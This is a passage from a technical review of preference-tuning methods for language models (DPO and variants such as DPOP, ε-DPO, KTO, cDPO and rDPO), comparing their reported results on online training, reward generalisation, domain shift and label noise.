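One remedy is to penalise any fall in the chosen response's probability directly. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as DPO-Positive (DPOP), which adds a term to the DPO loss:

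$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\rho(y_w)\big)\big]\Big)$$

DPOP's extra term is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as probable as it was under the reference model. In the worked example of DPO, log-ratios of +1 and −3 gave the same loss as −1 and −5. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, DPOP leaves the first loss at 0.51 but raises the second to 0.74. In the second case, it also pushes the chosen response's log-probability up six times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one's down.

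DPOP keeps the chosen response's probability from falling, but it also ties the model to the responses in the data. If the model can already write better ones, some fall may be desirable. This could matter for UltraFeedback, where most chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Razin and colleagues tested a related remedy, adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, which prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. They did not compare this with training on a random 5%, so part of the benefit may come from using fewer pairs. The earlier test with equal sets of 512 pairs is better evidence that similarity matters. Similarity may also help explain why Xiao and colleagues got poor results when the rejected response was almost as good as the chosen one.

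### Online and offline training compared

If unrated responses are the problem, rating the model's own responses during training should help. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that online methods clearly performed better, then tested possible reasons. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap by itself. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing responses. This matches the lack of correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate in the Pythia experiments.

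Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared supervised, contrastive and online methods on small artificial problems and full-size language models. They concluded that sampling from the model and lowering the probability of bad responses both help, and that combining them works best. They argue that both help by making training "mode-seeking". SFT has to give some probability to every example it imitates, whereas a mode-seeking method can concentrate on a few good responses and abandon the rest. DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses, so on this account it gets one of the two benefits.

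Xu and colleagues found larger differences. The first two results columns in the table are for Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, where helpfulness is measured relative to an existing model. The other two are for Code Llama 34B on programming problems, which automatic tests can check. "Repeated DPO" means DPO on new responses from the model, labelled by a reward model or by the tests.

| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContests |
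|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.1% | −2.12 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | – | 0.0% |
| Repeated DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 44.4% | 22.4% |

Sampling new responses let DPO match PPO on safety but not on helpfulness, and it did not make DPO useful for programming. The gap was smaller on ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

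These results depend on tuning. PPO at first scored 18.0% on the introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT model's score. It overtook SFT only after Xu and colleagues normalised its learning signal and used much larger batches, and it improved further when they slowly updated the reference model towards the trained one. They describe no similar effort for DPO, which scored zero on CodeContests and produced many meaningless fragments of code. That looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method. PPO also used test results for every new program the model generated, while DPO learned from existing solutions.

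Song and colleagues used hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO, unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name) to isolate one benefit of online sampling. This method uses the ordinary DPO loss on the fixed pairs but also samples new, unlabelled responses from the model to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. On Reddit summaries, it raised Pythia 2.8B's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. Pythia 1.4B's win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% and its KL divergence fell from 45 to 27. A Llama 3 model gained 2.3 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

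A real KL penalty therefore helps even when the model gets no new information about which responses are good. But it probably isn't the only advantage of online training, because HyPO still scored below PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better to new responses than DPO's implicit reward. This would fit Tang and colleagues' finding that poor coverage doesn't explain the whole gap.

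### Giving each pair its own β

Sampling during training makes DPO less simple, so other researchers have tried to control how far the model moves while keeping training offline. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes ε-DPO, which adjusts β separately for each preference pair.

For each pair, ε-DPO estimates how clearly the model would separate the two responses if β were slightly lower or slightly higher. It combines the scores that the trained model and the reference give to each token. Moving the trained model's scores a little further from the reference's approximates a lower β, and moving them closer approximates a higher one. The pair gets the lower β if separation steadily improves as β falls, the higher β if it steadily improves as β rises, and the current β otherwise. The average over the batch becomes the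 starting β for the next update. DPO already computes all these scores, so the method needs no extra passes through either model.

With ε = 0.01, a β of 0.1 becomes 0.099 or 0.101, but if every pair moved β in the same direction, it would change by a factor of 2.7 in 100 updates.

| Method (Llama-3-Instruct) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
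| SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 |
| β-DPO (adjusts β for each batch) | 43.4 | 38.2 | – |
| TR-DPO (updates the reference model) | 42.8–43.5 | 46.8–47.2 | 32.4–34.7 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

Lee and colleagues took all the results except their own from other papers. The DPO score comes from the SimPO paper, which tried only three values of β, so part of ε-DPO's lead may come from reaching a β that nobody had tried with plain DPO. On Mistral-Instruct, ε-DPO also beat SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (35.6% to 32.1%) but lost to it on Arena-Hard (17.2% to 21.0%).

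A second experiment is more informative because it compared the methods at several values of β and measured the KL divergence. Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic HH with β between 0.01 and 0.5. The best ε-DPO model had a higher win rate than the best DPO model. TR-DPO moved the model further from the original reference than either method and did worse than ε-DPO at the same KL divergence. Replacing the reference during training therefore seems to let the model move in ways that don't improve its responses.

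The methods also differ in which pairs they give a higher β. β-DPO raises it for pairs with a large implicit reward margin, on the theory that they contain little useful information. In Lee and colleagues' tests, ε-DPO tended to raise it for pairs with a small margin, where the model's preference was still uncertain. Both papers report gains over DPO, so the gains alone don't establish either explanation.

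### How far to move for a given number of comparisons

None of these methods says how far a model should move in the first place. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an answer in September 2026 that depends on the amount of preference data. They treat the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence the model may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in reward is at most

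$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit arises because the best of n random draws from a normal distribution is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and choosing it gives a KL divergence of about log n. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and nobody can identify a response better than the best of those. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a model can come within a constant factor of the bound if the comparisons are suitably chosen.

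The formula implies that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger one may let the model exploit errors in what it has learned. With p = 1, going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons would raise the best possible gain by about 12% and add only 2.3 to the corresponding KL divergence. If only 1% of responses were relevant to each prompt, the gain would rise by about 22%. This slow growth would help explain why small sets of pairs did so well in the experiments on data size.

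To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each prompt. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and only 80.3% for √M. The slow growth is well supported, but the exact formula is less certain, although √(log M) fit significantly better than the plain logarithm for the larger reward models. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

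Developers can't yet use log M as a setting for DPO. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing responses, and they leave training a language model on the preferences to future work. Picking the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of 8, whereas Song and colleagues' DPO models reached 45 to 69 on summaries of at most 53 tokens. Some of that divergence may have brought no gain, and training may need more of it than selection does for the same gain. The constants also matter, because with p = 1 the bound would stop rising after about 1,500 comparisons in an experiment limited to a KL divergence of 8, but the measured gains kept growing well beyond that.

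## Tests outside the training domain

On kinds of prompt that a DPO model wasn't trained on, its implicit reward may rank responses wrongly, or the model may write poor responses. Ranking and writing need separate tests, because a DPO model's ranking accuracy is a weak guide to how well it writes. DPO's implicit reward has been less accurate than a separate reward model on most data sets from sources other than the training data. In summarisation, one DPO model's win rate fell far more than an online model's when the inputs changed from Reddit posts to news articles, but the two models summarised the news about equally well.

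### Ranking responses from other data sets

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with a separate reward model. Both learned from the same preference pairs and started from the same language model. A reward ranks a pair correctly if it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

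Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on Chatbot Arena conversations, Anthropic HH or UltraFeedback. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own data set and on five other sets: the two remaining training sets, summaries of Reddit posts, answers to questions from a Reddit forum (WebGPT), and Nectar, a large collection of chat responses that GPT-4 compared. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models.

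| Training data | Own data, implicit reward | Own data, separate model | Other data, implicit reward | Other data, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Anthropic HH | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

On held-out pairs from the training data, the separate reward model and the implicit reward were about even, with the separate model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On the other data sets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward trailed by 3 points on average and by up to 7. The change of data set lowered accuracy more than the choice of reward did, by about 13 points for the implicit reward and about 10 for the separate model.

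The implicit reward was more accurate than the separate model in some tests. With Gemma 2B trained on Chatbot Arena, it was about one point more accurate on both UltraFeedback and Nectar. When the training data was Anthropic HH, it was about five points less accurate on Nectar and Chatbot Arena. Nectar takes some of its prompts from Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback, so some of the test data were less new than they seem.

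Lin and colleagues searched over learning rates and epochs for both kinds of reward, and also over β for DPO. They ran these searches only on UltraFeedback and reused the best settings for the other training sets. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so other settings might have ranked responses from new sources better.

### Changing the prompts or the responses

Data sets differ in both their prompts and their responses, so Lin and colleagues also ran more controlled tests with Gemma 2B. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had gone through several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 compared these responses using UltraFeedback's procedure. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The same annotators had judged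 both sets of summaries.

The implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model in both tests. The first test is more relevant to training, because training a model on its own responses requires a reward that can rank them. The second test changes more than the prompts, since a good summary of a news article also reads differently from a good summary of a Reddit post.

Lin and colleagues tested iterative DPO, which repeats DPO training on new preference pairs. They started with a Gemma 2B model already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, which had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. For two further rounds, they formed pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to each new prompt. The win rate rose to 13.9% when a separate reward model scored the responses, but only to 11.1% when the DPO model's implicit reward was used.

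Better handling of new responses may explain only part of the difference. For this model, the separate reward was already 2.7 points more accurate on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so it might have picked better pairs even without any shift in the data.

### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

The difference in accuracy is surprising because the two rewards use the same language model and the same loss. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute this difference to how each reward is computed. A separate reward model turns the prompt and the whole response into a single vector, then multiplies it by a learned vector to get the reward. The implicit reward is the sum of the log-ratios of the individual tokens.

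Suppose training changes only the final layer that turns vectors into rewards or token probabilities. After one small update on a preference pair, the separate model's reward for some other response y changes by

$$\Delta r(y)=c\,\big\langle h(y),\;h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big\rangle$$

where c is a positive number. If the vector for y resembles the chosen response's vector more than the rejected one's, its reward rises, even if the two responses share no words. Such vectors tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of a good response usually gains too.

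The implicit reward can move the other way. Take a prompt with four possible one-word answers, where "yes" and "sure" each have a probability of 40%, and "no" and "never" each have 10%. The training pair prefers "yes" to "no". The update raises the model's raw score for "yes", lowers its score for "no" by the same amount and leaves the other two scores alone. The probabilities must still sum to one, so for each unit of change in the raw scores, the log-probabilities change at these rates:

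| Answer | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" (chosen) | +0.7 |
| "No" (rejected) | −1.3 |
| "Sure" | −0.3 |
| "Never" | −0.3 |

The implicit reward for "sure" has fallen, although "sure" means the same as the chosen answer. It has fallen by exactly as much as the reward for "never", so the model has not learned which of the two is better. A separate reward model would rank them correctly if its vector for "sure" were close to its vector for "yes", and its vector for "never" close to its vector for "no".

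Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If training uses one-token responses and neither response in a test pair appeared in the training data, the implicit reward gives both the same score, however long training lasts. The separate model can still rank the pair correctly if its vectors separate good responses from bad ones. The proof assumes that the vectors stay fixed during training, but real training changes them. Real responses also consist mostly of words that occur in the training data, so the theorem describes an extreme case.

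### Reworded, translated and unfamiliar material

Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training all the parameters of four small language models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. When the responses were reworded without changing their meaning, the separate model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

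An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, and the choice of sentences may have contributed. Both of the reworded agreements begin with "My", as do two of the four original disagreements, so a reward that relies on particular tokens would easily mistake one for the other. This fits the proposed explanation, but the test used only four reworded sentences, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary text.

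In a larger test, Razin and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Implicit reward | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 64.6 | 75.2 |
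| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another source | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 51.7 | 50.5 |

On mathematics from another source, the implicit reward did little better than guessing, even though it had apparently learned the subject well. After training on UltraFeedback, however, it was ten points more accurate than the separate reward model on mathematics and code. It therefore seems to be weaker on unfamiliar wording than on unfamiliar subjects. Razin and colleagues do not explain why it did better than the separate model on some new subjects.

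Lin and colleagues got mixed results when they tested Gemma 2B on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. After training on UltraFeedback, the separate reward model scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. After training on Chatbot Arena conversations, the implicit reward did better, with 73.6% to 62.0%. Neither kind of reward is reliably better on reasoning problems, since the training data can reverse the order.

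The two papers also disagree about held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Lin and colleagues found an average difference of less than two points, whereas Razin and colleagues found one of more than ten. Razin and colleagues suggest that held-out responses amount to a mild change of wording, since they are similar in meaning to the training responses but worded differently. That should have affected Lin and colleagues' experiments too. The papers may disagree because they used different models or lengths of training, although Razin and colleagues report similar results with other learning rates and values of β.

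### Must a model learn to write before it can judge?

Other researchers had suggested that the implicit reward is harder to learn, because the same model must also produce good responses. Writing a correct proof is often harder than checking one, so a reward learned by a model that must also write proofs might be worse at checking them.

Razin and colleagues proved that a model can learn to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones without learning to generate correct ones. Its implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model would write a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could meet this condition and still write one only about once in 45 million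 attempts.

They confirmed this with a puzzle whose answer is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to its start. Such routes are hard to find in large networks but easy to check. A 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,000 networks of ten points each. Its implicit reward then identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. The same model produced no valid routes when it had to write them itself.

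Razin and colleagues also tested whether two technical differences explain the difference in accuracy. The implicit reward uses the vectors for every partial response, which may be misleading before the response is complete, so they trained a separate reward model on those vectors as well. They also removed the reference model from the implicit reward. The difference in accuracy remained in both cases, so dropping the reference model, as SimPO does, may not remove the dependence on wording.

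### Writing summaries in a new domain

Li's comparison found that differences between methods almost disappear on benchmarks unrelated to the training data. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) kept the task the same and changed the domain. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is an online method that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

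The three tasks were:

- summarising, with preferences about Reddit posts and a test on news articles;
- giving advice, with preferences from a Reddit forum about engineering and a test on one about cooking;
- responding safely, with preferences about cybercrime and a test on requests involving violence and physical harm.

For the first two tasks, GPT-5-nano compared each response with a human-written reference. The generalisation gap is the win rate in the training domain minus the win rate in the new one. The table shows the summarisation results for Llama models trained only on Reddit data.

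| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in their training domain. They argue that an offline method keeps reinforcing whatever distinguishes the chosen responses in a fixed set of pairs, while an online method learns from changing responses under a KL penalty. This is plausible, but the gap between offline and online methods is weak evidence for it on its own.

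### A small gap is not a high score

DPO and GRPO had almost equal win rates on news articles, at 58.1% and 58.8%. The gap between Reddit and news win rates was about eight times as large for DPO, almost entirely because DPO won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts and GRPO won 62.6%. Someone who needed only news summaries would have little reason to prefer either model, while someone who needed both kinds would prefer DPO. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better model, since DPO's gap would also have shrunk if it had done worse on Reddit posts.

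The changes from the shared SFT model are more informative. On news articles, DPO raised the win rate by 22.0 points, GRPO by 22.7 and PPO by 23.6. On Reddit posts, DPO raised it by 30.3 points and GRPO by 3.0, while PPO lowered it by 15.3. Training on preferences about Reddit posts therefore improved news summaries about as much with DPO as with the online methods.

Much of DPO's gap also existed before any training. The Llama base model already did 29.0 points worse on news than on Reddit posts, perhaps because the reference summaries for news were harder to beat. OLMo's gap was only 2.6 points before training, so the difficulty depends on the model as well as the articles. Karouzos and colleagues tested only one direction for each task, and a test from news to Reddit posts would help to separate the effect of training from the difficulty of each domain.

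The OLMo results show more clearly that a small gap can come from a lack of improvement. The two DPO models fine-tuned only on Reddit data had gaps of about one point, but one of them won just 41.1% of comparisons on Reddit posts, slightly less than the base model's 41.8%. When the earlier SFT stage used both Reddit posts and news, DPO's gap grew to 20.9 points and its win rate on news reached 66.9%.

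On Llama, the same mixed SFT raised DPO's win rate on news to 68.5%, above GRPO's 60.7%, although DPO's gap was still larger, at 19.2 points against 7.2. DPO depended heavily on the contents of the SFT stage, and without any SFT its win rate on news was only 38.3%.

Preference training with KTO or ORPO after the mixed SFT did not improve results on news. KTO reached 55.4% and ORPO 57.0%, compared with 57.3% for SFT alone. The training settings may be partly responsible. Karouzos and colleagues trained KTO at less than a tenth of DPO's learning rate, although KTO's inventors recommend a higher rate than DPO's. They also used a β of 0.1 for DPO, well above the best values in the comparisons with equal tuning.

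PPO is the least reliable part of the comparison. It made the model worse on the posts it was trained on, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to forgetting and PPO's instability. Rafailov and colleagues, using a different model and judge, found that PPO came close to DPO on Reddit posts, so PPO's 44% win rate here looks more like a poor run than a property of the method. The OLMo safety results also cast doubt on PPO as a test of online training. After mixed SFT and PPO, the model scored 36.6% on cybercrime and 49.5% on violence, close to the base model's 35.9% and 48.2%. GRPO is therefore the better example of what online training can do.

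### KTO's result on safety

For the safety task, Karouzos and colleagues measured the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe. KTO did especially well when it started from the base model without SFT. With OLMo, it scored 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence, while DPO in the same set-up scored 55.2% and 58.1%.

On Llama, KTO's score on violence was 70.5% without SFT but 35.5% after SFT on the cybercrime data, hardly better than the base model's 32.9%. When the SFT data also included examples about violence, KTO reached 64.1%. OLMo was less sensitive, with scores of 59% to 65% after the various kinds of SFT. KTO had an advantage in this experiment, but it depended heavily on the preceding SFT and the model.

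Karouzos and colleagues suggest that KTO may benefit from labelling each response separately as good or bad. However, they derived those labels from comparisons, so a harmful response could be labelled good if the other response was worse. The labels therefore gave no better information about which responses were safe than the data used for DPO.

The safety score also doesn't measure whether a response is useful or even makes sense. A model could score well by refusing harmless requests or by rambling about something else. Rambling is a particular risk without SFT, although it was less of a problem with KTO than with DPO in earlier experiments.

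GRPO's safety results are another reason to look at scores as well as gaps. With a reward model trained on the cybercrime preferences, GRPO scored 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence. With one trained on synthetic labels, it scored 99.8% and 95.6%. The gap was about four points in both cases.

### Synthetic labels from the target domain

The synthetic labels came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote up to three responses to each prompt in the new domain, such as a news article to summarise. Karouzos and colleagues labelled each of these responses as chosen and the original human response as rejected, without first comparing the two. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the larger model's news summary in 96.5%.

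This improved the Llama model's news summaries far more than changing the training method did. The win rate was 83.4% for SFT, 83.0% for KTO, 82.4% for ORPO, 80.2% for GRPO and 78.5% for DPO. SFT uses only the chosen responses and still did as well as any other method. The gain therefore came mainly from imitating a stronger model, and the rejected responses added little.

The test also favours this procedure, because a model wins by beating a human reference summary, the kind of summary labelled as the worse response in the synthetic pairs. The high win rates show that the training achieved its aim, but not necessarily that news readers would prefer the model's summaries as often.

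Karouzos and colleagues also had the larger model write responses to Reddit posts, to find out whether its quality or the new domain mattered more. The table shows the resulting win rates on news articles.

| Training data | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human data about Reddit posts | 36.1 | 58.1 |
| Synthetic data about Reddit posts | 44.2 | 62.9 |
| Synthetic data about news articles | 83.4 | 78.5 |

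For DPO, better responses to Reddit posts added 4.8 points, and switching from Reddit posts to news added another 15.6. For both methods, most of the gain came from using examples from the right domain.

A tenth of the synthetic data worked nearly as well as all of it. On news articles, DPO fell from 78.5% to 77.1%, while SFT, KTO and ORPO improved by 0.2 to 1.4 points. On Reddit posts, ORPO fell from 96.8% to 92.3% and SFT from 95.7% to 92.8%. The full set covered about 287,000 articles, so a tenth is still roughly 29,000, well above the few thousand pairs that sufficed in several experiments within a single domain. Karouzos and colleagues did not try anything smaller. Using less data saves computing time for the larger model but not human labelling, since the method needs no human preference labels in the new domain.

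On Llama, synthetic labels also raised safety scores on violence above 95% for every method except PPO. On OLMo, SFT on the synthetic responses scored 95.6%. Adding DPO lowered this to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. DPO had also reduced refusals in *Unintentional Unalignment*, but Karouzos and colleagues did not test whether the cause was the same.

### Less variety

Imitating one larger model made the summaries much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama model write 16 summaries per article for 500 news articles, and measured how much the 16 differed in meaning. The score is one minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), so 0 means all 16 are equivalent.

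| Training | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit data only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Mixed SFT, then Reddit preferences | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Synthetic news data | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With synthetic data, SFT alone reduced variety as much as DPO did, so the larger model's responses are a more likely cause than any preference loss. The online methods, PPO and GRPO, kept more variety, perhaps because they learn from their own responses. But among the models trained only on Reddit data, KTO produced more varied summaries than either online method, and PPO produced the least varied of all.

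Summaries of different articles became more alike too. Those of pieces about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began with "The article discusses" and then described what the author argued or advised. Karouzos and colleagues found this pattern in about 10% of summaries after DPO on synthetic data, close to the larger model's rate of 10.5%, but in only about 0.2% of human ones. A judge that sees one summary at a time cannot notice the repetition. For news summaries, consistency may be worth the loss of variety, and the repeated summaries contradicted each other less often. The loss would matter more for creative writing.

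### Judges that miss the wrong style

On the advice task, the gaps were small for every method, at most about eight points in either direction. This could mean that training on engineering advice teaches a model to give good advice in general, or that the judge, which compared answers only on helpfulness, didn't detect when the style was wrong. For example, when asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a DPO model trained on engineering answers described dripping fat, smoke and fire risk, while another model described stock and gravy.

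Karouzos and colleagues therefore tried a second judge prompt, which also required a professional cook's manner and ordinary kitchen vocabulary. These are the win rates on cooking questions for the Llama models:

| Training | Standard judge | Judge that also checks style |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, engineering | 60.1 | 57.1 |
| SFT, cooking | 64.9 | 61.5 |
| DPO, engineering | 61.5 | 57.6 |
| DPO, synthetic cooking data | 75.5 | 79.0 |

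The models trained on engineering answers lost 3 to 4 points, while the DPO model trained on synthetic cooking answers gained 3.5. Karouzos and colleagues take this as evidence that the standard judge had failed to detect a mismatch in style. But the SFT model trained on real answers from the cooking forum also lost 3.5 points, even though its answers should have matched the forum's style. The second judge may have given lower scores to Reddit users' informal writing in general and higher scores to the larger model's polished prose.

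In 60 comparisons from each forum, the standard judge agreed with individual human annotators 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators were not required to know about cooking or engineering, and they answered the same question about helpfulness as the judge, so they could have overlooked the same faults.

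## Tests with wrong preference labels

Preference data always contain some wrong labels. Most tests of their effect add more by randomly swapping chosen and rejected responses. Swapping a fifth of the labels usually lowers DPO's score by a few points, although in one test it fell by 14.4. Variants that correct for an assumed error rate have given mixed results. Variants that give less weight to pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model have done better, though mostly in tests by their inventors. Random swaps don't represent consistent biases well, such as annotators' preference for long responses.

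### Random flips, disagreement and bias

To inject noise, researchers swap the two responses in a randomly chosen share of the pairs, then train every method on the altered data. They control how many labels they swap, but not how many were already wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected published error rates of 19% to 37% for people's labels on MT-Bench questions, and broadly similar rates for AI judges and reward models. Some of these "errors" are disagreements in which neither person was necessarily wrong. The 19% matches the share of MT-Bench comparisons on which Zheng and colleagues' human experts disagreed with each other.

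When researchers swap preference labels at random to add noise, they also correct some labels that were already wrong. If a share e of the labels is wrong at the start and they swap a share ε, the new error rate is e(1 − ε) + (1 − e)ε. With 25% wrong at the start, swapping 20% gives an error rate of 35%, and swapping 40% gives 45%. The labels in a data set described as having "40% noise" may therefore be close to random.

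Random swaps are equally likely to affect every pair, but real annotators disagree more often when two responses are about equally good. A biased annotator also repeats the same kind of mistake, so these errors don't cancel out over many pairs as random ones partly do.

### Why DPO gives contradictory pairs the most weight

DPO's weight for a pair is σ(−m), where m is the margin in favour of the response labelled better. If a model correctly favours one response by a margin of 4, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.018. If the labels are swapped, the margin is −4 and the weight is 0.98, about 55 times as much. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that this weighting amplifies mistakes in the labels.

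The damage has a limit, however. For example, 100 similar pairs on which everyone would agree might include 20 with swapped labels. At a margin of 4 in favour of the better response, the 80 correct pairs have a total weight of 1.4 and the 20 swapped pairs have 19.6, so the margin shrinks. It settles at about 1.4, where each group has a total weight of 16. The model then gives the better response an 80% chance of winning instead of near-certainty, but still ranks the two responses correctly.

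Liang and colleagues proved a general version. If a share p of people prefer a response and a share η of the labels are flipped at random, the best model under DPO predicts a preference of p + (1 − 2p)η. A 90% preference becomes 74% at a flip rate of 20% and 58% at 40%. The response most people prefer still ranks first at any flip rate below 50%.

This result assumes unlimited data. In a finite data set, label flips also weaken the evidence from each pair, and a large network that trains for several epochs can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over similar pairs.

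### cDPO and rDPO: correcting for an assumed error rate

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023, treats each label as having a probability ε of being wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed robust DPO (rDPO) as an alternative. Write ℓ₊ for the DPO loss with the label as given and ℓ₋ for the loss with the label reversed. The two methods combine them as follows:

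$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{+}+\varepsilon\,\ell_{-},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{+}-\varepsilon\,\ell_{-}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the first worked example of DPO, the margin was 0.4 and the loss was 0.51; reversing the label gives a loss of 0.91. With ε = 0.2, the cDPO loss is 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.91, or about 0.59. The rDPO loss is (0.8 × 0.51 − 0.2 × 0.91) / 0.6, or about 0.38.

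The minus sign in rDPO makes its loss, averaged over possible flips, equal the DPO loss on the correct label. Suppose the label in the example is right, which gives an rDPO loss of 0.38. A flip would raise the loss to 1.05. Flips occur 20% of the time, so the average is 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 1.05, or 0.51, which is the DPO loss on the correct label. The same average is 0.59 for ordinary DPO and 0.64 for cDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that this equality holds for rDPO at any flip rate below one half, provided that ε is set to the true rate.

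cDPO subtracts ε from DPO's weight, lowering it from 0.40 to 0.20 in the example. The weight reaches zero at a margin of about 1.4 and is negative beyond it, so cDPO has a finite target, as IPO does. rDPO instead adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's weight, raising it to 0.73. Its weight never falls below 0.33, however large the margin, and its loss has no lower limit. The larger weight helps if errors average out over many similar pairs, but could do harm if the model learns each pair separately, because rDPO also pushes harder in the wrong direction on swapped pairs.

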